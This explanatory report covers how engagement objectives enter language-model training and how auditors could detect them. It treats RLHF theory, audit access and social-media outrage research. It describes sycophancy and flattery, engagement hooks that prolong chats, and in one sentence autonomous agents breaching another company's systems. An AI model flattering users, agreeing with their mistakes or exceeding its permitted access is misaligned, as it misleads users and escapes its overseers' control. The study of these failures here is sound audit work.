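# Detecting When a Generative Model's Outputs Are Shaped by Engagement Rather Than Accuracy

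## How engagement can enter a model's training, and what an auditor has to show

Generative language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI. Developers train them first on large amounts of existing text and then on judgements of the models' answers. Many of those judgements record what people liked, such as which of two answers an annotator picked, whether a user clicked a thumbs-up, or whether the user kept chatting or came back the next day. An engagement objective is a training or selection target that rewards what users do or click, regardless of whether the answer was correct. An accuracy objective rewards answers for being true and well supported. Developers often mix the two, and outsiders seldom know in what proportion. An auditor, here anyone independent who examines the finished system, has to work out from limited evidence whether engagement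 has shaped what the model tells people.

### From raw text to a chatbot

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. After pretraining alone, the model was asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It correctly supplied George W. Bush, but then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

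Next, the developer trains the model on example questions with good answers, written by people or by other models. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, still uses next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. The model learns to answer questions, and it also learns the tone of the examples. If they are warm, the model may be warm too, before anyone has measured how users react.

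Next, annotators make preference comparisons. They see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is far easier than writing a good answer. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, because it only had to be better than the other and both may be wrong.

The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The standard version uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer an answer scoring *a* to one scoring *b* is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The formula has no term for accuracy, so the scores reflect whatever influenced the annotators' choices, and accuracy affects them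 only to the extent that annotators noticed it.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the base policy (the model before this round of tuning) keeps the text from degenerating. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the weights directly on the comparisons. Newer training adds rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a maths problem, and these rewards come closest to a pure accuracy objective.

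Commercial systems combine several reward signals, which are scores that make some outputs more likely and others less. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company rewards, and says that their relative weights shape the resulting behaviour. For a model built this way, it is useful to ask how much weight engagement had and how it affected the outputs.

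### Four routes for engagement

Engagement can enter a model's training unintentionally, when annotators prefer answers that please them. Sycophancy, meaning agreeing with, validating or flattering a user beyond what the facts or merits support, is a familiar bias in preference data. Lambert attributes it to human tendencies that developers often fail to cover in their labelling instructions. Other developers explicitly ask annotators to judge engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators for that project ranked competing answers by how engaging they were. Both kinds of developer could truthfully say they train on human preferences.

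A developer can also reward a model for explicit feedback from real users, such as clicks on a reaction button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reaction in the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They trained a reward model on this set to predict the chance of a heart, and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly as a proxy for retention, since a ten-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

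Behavioural metrics don't require users to click anything. Nie and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. They judged it too easy to exploit as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, so they used it to help rank candidate answers, and the top-ranked answers became training examples for the next round of fine-tuning. A behavioural metric can therefore shape a model through its training examples even if it is not part of the reward signal. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) optimises for engagement more directly, using DPO to make replies that lead to stronger engagement more likely. It treats conversation length as a reasonable indicator of engagement in casual chat.

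Finally, a developer can use engagement to choose which version to release. In an A/B test, a developer assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Nie and colleagues typically gave the new and the current model 10% of traffic each for a week. They measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and depth, the average amount of engagement among those who did. The team also changed its reinforcement learning algorithm after one method produced 1.52% more breadth than another in these tests. OpenAI's small-scale tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A developer that always releases the candidate people use most is selecting for engagement even if every reward in training concerned correctness, and an auditor who inspected only the rewards would miss this selection.

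### Flattery, intensity and outrage

The kind of reply such training produces depends on what people respond to. Suppose a user complains that a colleague took credit for her work. A flattering reply calls her the most talented person in the office. An emotionally intense one calls the news devastating and uses many exclamation marks. An outraged one calls the colleague a thief who deserves public exposure.

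Two scales help to separate these. Valence is how positive or negative the emotion in a text is, and arousal is how intense it is. Flattery has positive valence and can be calm. Emotional intensity is high arousal, whether the feeling is joy or despair. Moral outrage is anger at whoever the speaker blames for a perceived wrong, so it has a target as well as negative valence and high arousal.

An auditor who measures only one of these can miss the others. Han and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier over their heart-optimised models and found a more positive tone, but more outrage would have lowered the same measure. Different engagement targets also lead to different conversations. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compares objectives by their effect on predicted retention, a model's estimate of whether users will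 return. An objective built on user agreement alone recovered 95% of the improvement from the full combination of signals. Rewarding the length of users' messages raised measures of distress and drew out rumination.

The categories can also overlap. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 lists flattery alongside "fueling anger" and reinforcing negative emotions. A model that agrees with a furious user may produce outrage through sycophancy, which is a different fault from introducing anger the user hadn't expressed.

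### Three claims that need separate evidence

An auditor might claim that a model's outputs are engaging, that an engagement objective made them so, or that this objective made them less accurate. Each claim needs its own evidence, though the three are easy to confuse.

A user works out that 0.999… (repeating) equals 1 and asks whether she has made a mistake. The model replies, "No mistake, you're exactly right! Most people never question this. Want to see a proof that takes three lines?" The reply compliments her and ends with an offer that is arguably an engagement hook, a phrase that prolongs the conversation without serving the request. An LLM judge, a language model used to label such traits, might well mark the reply as engaging. But the two numbers are equal, so a model trained only for accuracy should also agree with her.

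An auditor also cannot tell from the reply where its manner came from. It may have come from tutors on web forums in the pretraining data, the people who wrote the fine-tuning examples, or a hidden instruction to be encouraging. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that even manipulative behaviour can come from imitating human text. Nie and colleagues stripped all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so the reward could not favour them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that the model was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

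Suppose instead that the user had insisted that 0.999… is less than 1, and the model had agreed. The answer would be wrong and would look sycophantic, but its cause would still be unknown. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lineages of open models, each a single training path ending in a released model, across 741 checkpoints. They presented a verdict on a moral question as though the model had given it, then had the user either voice the opposite opinion or make a neutral remark. OLMo-3 7B was more likely to drop the verdict after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark. This difference in probability rose from 0.24 to 0.59 early in the training stage that introduced instruction-style text, before any preference training. Across 29 lineages, the training after the base model changed the difference by a median of 0.11, up in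 some and down in others. That training had much more influence on which questions a released model gave way on. A high rate of yielding in a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence about its rewards, and an auditor needs to compare the chatbot with the base policy.

An auditor also can't infer a behaviour from an incentive for it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training, but they stress that the system may never show the behaviour, for instance because it had too little data or training. Proof that a developer rewarded thumbs-up clicks therefore doesn't establish that the clicks changed the model's behaviour.

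To establish cause, an auditor needs to know what the model would have been like without the engagement signal. Han and colleagues used the cleanest design, comparing three versions of a model trained identically except for the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. An auditor could test whether accuracy suffered by asking all three versions questions with known answers.

An auditor should not assume that engagement rather than accuracy shaped a model's outputs, because the two often agree. People like answers that work. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions were generally positively correlated with helpfulness, and that users often gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct. But users can reward only the accuracy they can recognise, and the reward model trained on those hearts was poor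 at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Engagement and accuracy can diverge when users cannot check an answer or would prefer a wrong one, and an auditor will learn little about this from ordinary questions.

### What different kinds of access can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation, deployment details and internal evaluations. Conversation logs should be treated as a separate category here, because they record what users did after each output.

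| What the auditor has | Are the outputs engaging? | Did an engagement objective cause it? | Did accuracy suffer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Reveals praise, hooks and tone, but not how users respond | At most a hint, when two versions differ | Reveals errors, not their origin |
| Conversation logs | Yes, including users' behaviour | Only with knowledge of how training changed between versions | Reveals errors on real questions, if someone checks the answers |
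| Reward signals and weights | Reveals which traits the reward favours | Yes, if the auditor can retrain without the signal | Yes, if both versions then face questions with known answers |
| Company records | Yes, through A/B results | Establishes that the objective existed and how much it counted; its effect needs a controlled comparison | Yes, if the developer tested accuracy with and without the signal |

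*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because this yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Casper and colleagues object that no auditor can test every possible input, and that a developer who knows the tests can patch the model's answers to them. Both the argument and the objections apply to engagement, so an auditor should look for flattery in a model's outputs but look elsewhere for its cause.

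A determined outsider may learn somewhat more. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an auditor who uploads documents containing a distinctive trigger, gives feedback on the answers that follow, and checks after later training whether the model's behaviour has shifted. The method needs token probabilities and is designed to detect whether a provider trains on the documents its system retrieves. A similar method might detect training on thumbs-up clicks, but it would not show how much those clicks had changed the answers that other users get.

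More testing can sometimes make up for limited access to a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports simulated audits in which extra queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating a model's unfairness between groups. Access to the model's internals was decisive, however, for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Tracing flattery to a training signal is probably more like the second task, because more outputs cannot show how the developer trained the model.

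Auditors rarely get that fact. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. It recommends that auditors see training processes and governance records and interview staff. Access was narrower than that even after a serious incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

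## What theory predicts an engagement reward will do to outputs

If we know which answers a reward signal favours, we can calculate which traits RLHF will make more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) does this for sycophancy, but its main theorem holds for any trait that can be scored on a bounded scale, such as emotional intensity or outrage. The theorem makes no assumption about where the reward came from, so it covers engagement rewards, but an auditor cannot use it to identify engagement as the source.

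### From a reward to a new policy

Take a single prompt. The base policy gives each possible answer *y* a probability, base(*y*), and the reward signal gives it a score, r(*y*). Training looks for new probabilities, new(*y*), that earn a high average reward without straying far from the base policy. It maximises

average of r(*y*) − (1/β) × average of log(new(*y*)/base(*y*)),

where both averages run over answers from the new policy. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the optimisation pressure, and a large β makes straying cheap.

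To find the maximum, define a policy that multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(βr):

best(*y*) = base(*y*) × e^(βr(*y*)) / Z.

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(*y*) = (1/β) log(best(*y*)/base(*y*)) + (1/β) log Z. If we put this expression into the objective, the base probabilities cancel and leave

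(1/β) log Z − (1/β) × (KL divergence of new from best).

The first term doesn't depend on the new policy. The penalty from the second term is zero only when the new policy equals "best", so "best" is the optimum.

Now let g(*y*) be the score of some trait, for instance 1 if an answer is emotionally intense and 0 if it isn't. Under the new policy, the average of g equals the base policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives the central result:

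change in g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Here it is calculated over the base policy's answers to that prompt. Since Z is always positive, a trait increases exactly when its covariance with e^(βr) is positive. This can happen even if nobody intended the trait or explicitly rewarded it.

### An example with emotional intensity

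Suppose 20% of the base policy's answers to a prompt are emotionally intense, each earns 0.5 more reward than a plain answer, and β is 2. If we set the reward for plain answers to 0, a plain answer has a weight e^(βr) of 1 and an intense answer has a weight of e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. Z is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.72, or about 1.34. The share of intense answers roughly doubles, from 20% to 0.54/1.34, or about 40%.

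For a yes-or-no trait with base share *p*, the change also contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the base policy is evenly split and zero when the policy always or never shows the trait. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the base policy gives the same facts with high confidence whatever the user believes, the reward has little sycophancy to amplify.

When the pressure is weak (small β), e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is roughly β × Cov(g, r). For a yes-or-no trait, comparing the average reward of answers that have the trait with the average of those that don't is then enough. In the example, this approximation gives a rise of 16 points, while the exact rise is 20. At β = 0.2, it gives 1.60 points, while the exact rise is 1.65.

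Average rewards can be misleading under strong pressure, because e^(βr) gives enormous weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose instead that every intense answer earns 1, while plain answers earn 0 except for one in twenty that earns 5. Intense answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.25. Their share rises from 20% to 21% at β = 0.5, but falls to under 8% at β = 1 because the few high-scoring plain answers receive most of the weight. An auditor who has the reward model should therefore look at the whole spread of scores.

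The same quantities determine how large a correction would stop the growth. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest change to the trained policy that would stop it is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every answer with the trait. In the first example, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the advantage that intense answers had. The researchers did not test the correction in training, and it would need a reliable detector for the trait.

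### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward without changing any weights. In best-of-N selection, the base policy generates N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Meta's team picked training examples for its AI characters in a similar way.

Let U be the share of base answers that score no higher than a given answer, so U is near 1 for the highest-scoring answers. If no scores tie, best-of-N changes the average of a trait g by N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). The average rises when the highest-scoring answers have more of the trait.

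If intense answers always outscore plain ones, the best of four is plain only when all four are plain. That happens with probability 0.8⁴, about 41%, so the share of intense answers rises from 20% to about 59%. Selection uses only the ranking, so a consistent lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 0.5. A predictor of user behaviour that only slightly favours intense answers could therefore change the outputs considerably, provided that nothing else in the score outweighs it.

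### How annotators' preferences enter the reward

In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one answer to another equals the difference between the two answers' rewards. Suppose one answer in each pair agrees with a user's mistake and the other corrects it. If data are unlimited and preferences follow the model, the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer equal the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. If this average is positive, weak optimisation will increase agreement with users' mistakes. Shapira and colleagues show that this still holds when real preferences deviate somewhat from the model, as long as the annotators' bias is large relative to the deviation.

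An auditor with access to preference data should measure how strongly annotators prefer a trait as well as how often. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Annotators pick the agreeing answer in about 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09 because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins.

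Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might favour agreement because supportive answers feel kinder, and because annotators who share the user's misconception will think the agreeing answer is right. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. This would apply to explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up or heart reaction, which comes from the person who wrote the prompt, whereas a hired annotator usually judges someone else's conversation.

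### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's previous answer with "Are you sure?" They generated 128 answers to each prompt, telling the model to support the user's stance in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

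On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received a higher average reward than the corrections. The figure was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges. Because corrections scored higher on most prompts, an average over many questions could hide the problem. An auditor would do better to report how the effect varies between prompts.

The team then split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement and applied best-of-N to a different model, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

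This is good evidence that the sign of the reward gap carries over from artificially steered answers to ordinary ones, but weaker evidence about what causes the gap. The instruction to support the user probably changed the answers' tone as well as their content, and the team did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. Some of the apparent reward for agreement could therefore be a reward for warmth. The experiment also did not use a reward learned from clicks or retention, so its 30–40% figure may not hold for an engagement objective.

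### Reading the reward back from the model

The formula for the optimal policy also works in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the work that introduced DPO, used the rearranged version:

r(*y*) = (1/β) × log(tuned(*y*)/base(*y*)) + a constant for the prompt.

(Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) An auditor who can compute an answer's probability under both the tuned model and the base policy can therefore recover the answer's reward, up to a constant shared by all answers to that prompt. The constant cancels when the auditor compares two answers to the same prompt.

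In the example with 20% intense answers, tuning multiplies the probability of each intense answer by about 2.02 and that of each plain answer by about 0.74. The logarithms of these factors are 0.70 and −0.30, which differ by 1. Dividing by β = 2 gives the original reward gap of 0.5. An auditor who doesn't know β learns only that β times the gap is 1, which would also be true if both were 1.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward changes neither the preferences the reward predicts nor the policy that maximises it. Suppose people who ask about their relationships return more often than people who ask about tax, whatever the chatbot tells them. A retention reward would score every answer about relationships higher, but the log ratio would not include this bonus. The omission does little harm, since the bonus cannot favour one answer over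 another to the same question.

The identity is exact only if training reached the optimum and the auditor has the right base policy. Real training stops early, passes through several stages and uses networks that cannot represent every policy. An auditor who compares a finished chatbot with the pretrained model will also measure the effects of supervised fine-tuning, which used no reward. On real models, the log ratio is best read as a summary of which answers tuning favoured.

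### Why outputs may not identify the cause

Suppose two developers start from the same base policy. One hires annotators who like lively prose, and its reward model gives intense answers an extra 0.5. The other's reward model predicts whether users will return the next day, and it also gives intense answers an extra 0.5 because intensity makes a return more likely. If the rewards agree on all other answers, the formula gives the same optimal policy for both. No number of prompts, nor even exact token probabilities, could then show which model was trained on a behavioural metric.

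Mixed rewards make the effect of an engagement reward harder to identify. If a developer adds up scores for helpfulness, safety and retention, the tuned model depends only on the total. A 0.5 advantage for intense answers might come entirely from helpfulness, entirely from retention, or from any mix of the two.

Inferring rewards from behaviour is known as inverse reinforcement learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to measure this ambiguity. They take pairs of answers, one from a tuned model and one from its baseline, and assume that the hidden reward tends to prefer the tuned model's answer. From these pairs they calculate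 a probability distribution over possible rewards. A wide distribution means that many different rewards could still explain the answers, and more pairs should narrow it.

They tested the method on a model they had trained to be less toxic, so they knew the true reward. Retraining the baseline on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as the real one had. That is encouraging for an auditor who wants to know what a model's training favoured. But the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, and if the relevant feature is missing, the distribution can narrow around a wrong explanation. Even with a perfect estimate, an auditor couldn't tell the two imaginary developers apart, because their rewards are the same.

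A model's outputs can help identify what shaped them when the suspected causes predict different outputs. Annotators who compare single answers would probably mark down one that withholds half the solution and promises the rest tomorrow, whereas a retention metric might favour it. If tuning made such answers more common, annotators' taste for lively prose would be a less convincing explanation. But annotators told to judge engagement, like those Meta used, might still have chosen them. An auditor should look for prompts on which the rival explanations predict different outputs, then ask for training records to distinguish between any explanations that remain.

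### A/B tests as selection among versions

The same reasoning applies to release decisions based on A/B tests. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a blog post, quotes press reporting that OpenAI used intelligence and safety scores to narrow many candidates for an April GPT-4o update to a handful, then A/B tested those. If a company repeatedly releases whichever candidate retains users best, it is running a slow evolutionary search for retention. This also resembles reinforcement learning in which a whole version gets a reward of 1 if retention rises and 0 if it doesn't.

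The covariance argument also applies to selection between model versions. A trait grows if candidate versions with more of it score higher on the metric. For example, engineers might change a model to improve its science answers and accidentally make it slightly more flattering. If flattery raises retention, the test will favour that version.

Choosing which model updates to keep based on user retention usually puts only weak pressure on outputs. Each decision to keep or drop an update carries at most one bit of information, while reinforcement learning scores many individual answers. Suppose a company has four candidate models whose shares of intense answers vary around 20% with a standard deviation of two points. If it always picked the most intense model, the share would rise by about two points on average, compared with 39 points if it picked the most intense of four individual answers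 each time. If it picked the model with the highest retention instead, and intensity had a correlation of only 0.3 with retention across models, the expected rise would be about 0.6 points. Ten such rounds could add up to six points if each brought new variation among the candidates.

Caution is also warranted because outsiders seldom know which metric decided a release, and companies may weigh several metrics or overrule the result. Selecting for retention may also improve accuracy, since the two often go together. An auditor with access to the rejected candidates could test directly whether the released versions were consistently more flattering or less accurate.

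### When more engagement leaves users worse off

Even a reliable rise in engagement has more than one explanation. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person whose behaviour while scrolling through a feed departs from their considered preferences. An impulsive part of the user, called system 1, takes the next item automatically, while a reflective part, system 2, weighs whether to stay. In the model, the user's real preferences are those of system 2. The platform aims to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

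Three numbers describe the content. Each item has an average value *v* to the reflective user, who could get a value of W from doing something else. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective user still wants more. There is also a probability *p*, which they call moreishness, that the impulsive part takes the next item regardless. The expected session length and net benefit are

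length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

benefit = (*v* − W)/(1 − *q*) − *p*W/(1 − *p*).

Let *v* = 3, W = 1, *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0. The session lasts two items on average and the benefit is 4. Raising *q* to 0.75 doubles the session to four items and the benefit to 8. Raising *p* to 2/3 instead also doubles the session to four items, but halves the benefit to 2. The platform sees the same increase in session length either way. If it keeps raising *p*, A/B tests on session length would show steady gains until *p* = 0.8, where sessions reach six items and the benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point the user stops visiting.

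The model assumes that items are independent draws from a fixed mix and that users can accurately predict whether a visit will be worthwhile. It also describes a feed, in which the next item appears automatically. A chatbot user has to type a reply, which probably weakens the automatic pull. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that when the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best available, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer with less value per item. The second possibility fits chatbots well, since a chatbot could spread a simple repair over six messages. Engagement is a nearly harmless target, they show, when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value.

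They suggest surveys as a remedy. As sessions get longer, satisfaction must eventually fall if *p* exceeds *q* and rise if *q* exceeds *p*. An auditor who could match users' ratings to conversation lengths could therefore distinguish the two cases, which is not possible from session length alone.

In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) study competition between content creators. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and in tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Users like quality and dislike tricks, and they leave if an item is worse than their alternative. The platform recommends the most engaging item that the user will still accept.

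If users are all alike and tricks take effort to produce, items with more tricks have at least as much quality as the others, because creators add just enough quality to make the tricks tolerable. By the same reasoning, an engagement hook at the end of a chatbot's answer is poor evidence that the answer is wrong. To test whether tricks and quality rise together, Immorlica and colleagues used a survey of 1,730 Twitter users about tweets in their feeds, with the author's anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of favourites as a proxy for quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But favourites are a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry tweets attract more of them.

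In a simple linear version of the model, again with identical users, engagement ranking leaves people worse off than random recommendations do, provided that even effortless content has some value to them. When tricks take no effort, engagement ranking leads creators to add them until users are barely willing to stay, whereas random recommendations give creators no reason to use any. When users differ, engagement ranking can leave them better or worse off than random recommendations. It can also produce less total engagement than ranking by quality, because creators target narrow groups and put less effort into their content.

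These results are about competing creators, so they apply only loosely to a single chatbot. But the easy trick has a counterpart in the covariance formula, because reinforcement learning can most easily increase what the base policy already does fairly often. Suppose a flattering answer has a base probability of 30%, a correct solution to a hard problem has one of 0.1%, and the reward multiplies the odds of each by 2.72. Flattery rises to 54%, while the correct solution rises to less than 0.3%. By the same arithmetic, if earlier training has made a chatbot's angry answers very rare, a moderate engagement reward should increase flattery and warmth long before it produces much outrage.

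## What recommender-system research shows about engagement and outrage

Most direct evidence that engagement objectives promote outrage comes from social media. Recommender systems choose and order the posts or videos each user sees, and on the large platforms they do this mainly by predicting what the user will engage with. Researchers have found ways to estimate what the same user would have seen without engagement ranking, and they have good evidence that this ranking led Twitter users to see angrier posts. The evidence is more mixed on whether such ranking changes people's attitudes, and on how much of a feed's political slant comes from the engagement objective.

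### Facebook's weights on reactions

Outsiders know an unusual amount about Facebook's engagement objective because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents in 2021. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, uses them to reconstruct how the company had weighted users' reactions. Facebook scored every post for each user by combining many signals, including how likely the post was to attract likes, comments and emoji reactions. The highest-scoring posts went to the top of the feed.

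From 2017, Facebook counted each of its five new reactions (love, haha, wow, sad and angry) as five likes because it believed that posts with these reactions kept people engaged. Suppose the system predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a friend's holiday photo. For a post about a corrupt mayor, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of an angry reaction. If nothing else counted, the photo would score 0.10 and the mayor post would score 0.04 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.14, so the mayor post would rank first. If an angry reaction were worth only 1.5 likes, the mayor post would score 0.07 and rank below the photo.

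Facebook cut the weight of each of its five reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised love and sad to two. The 2018 changes also gave more weight to comments and reshares, under a metric called "meaningful social interactions". A reply to a post could count for as much as 30 likes. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a short account of the leaked documents, the 2018 changes brought people more posts from friends and family but also led to a surge of divisive content.

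Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post's headline because the extra weight applied to all the new reactions, not just to anger. The criticism is fair. According to a 2020 document, Facebook users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. If each angry or love click counted as five likes, the angry clicks would be worth about 2 billion likes and the love clicks 55 billion, so the formula gave love far more total weight than anger.

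Anger still mattered because angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that they were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. The covariance argument predicts this kind of side effect.

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This is some of the best available evidence that one engagement signal had been making a platform's output worse. But Facebook changed other weights at the same time, so the improvement may not be due to this change alone, and Merrill and Oremus do not report the size of the effects.

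### What people share and what they learn to post

An engagement objective can promote hostile posts only if people engage with them. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to the other political side, such as the names of its politicians. Each such word was associated with about 67% more shares or retweets, compared with 14% for a negative emotional word and 10% for a word that was both moral and emotional. Words about the poster's own side had no significant association with sharing on average. On Facebook, each word about the other side was also associated with 2.2 times as many angry reactions.

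Naming an opponent isn't always hostile, so the word count is only a proxy for hostility, although the angry reactions suggest it is a reasonable one. The platforms' algorithms determined who saw each post, so it is harder to tell how much of the extra sharing came from users' tastes and how much from the ranking. Rathje and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

The effect on engagement also depends on current events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examines partisan accounts around the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, both in July 2024. Hostility toward the other side usually predicted engagement best, but solidarity with one's own side became much more predictive just after each group's leadership came under threat. An auditor who tested a system only in quiet weeks could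 therefore misjudge what its engagement signal rewards.

Likes and shares also influence what people write next. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) used a classifier to label outrage in 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. When a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares, the user posted about 2–3% more outrage the next day. The estimate controls for how much the user tweeted and for feedback on other tweets. The effect on negative sentiment in general was smaller than the effect on outrage among politically engaged users and absent among other users, so the pattern seems fairly specific to outrage.

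Because those results are also correlational, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each on a simulated Twitter. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose an outraged or a neutral tweet to post and then saw how many likes it received. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as the rounds went on. In the second, half of the participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to prefer those. Outrage therefore grows when an audience rewards it, not simply because a platform counts likes.

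### Two feeds for the same user

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of ranking by comparing what 806 US Twitter users saw in February 2023 with what they would have seen without it. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers built a reverse-chronological feed from the ten newest tweets by accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

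The table gives the average difference between the feeds, in standard deviations (SD) of each outcome in the chronological feed. The SD measures how much an outcome varies from tweet to tweet.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
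| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

The increase in anger was about twice the increase in sadness or anxiety. Labels from GPT-4 gave similar results, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on who judged the tweets. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) independently compared the two kinds of feed at around the same time and, according to Milli and colleagues, also found more emotional content in the ranked one.

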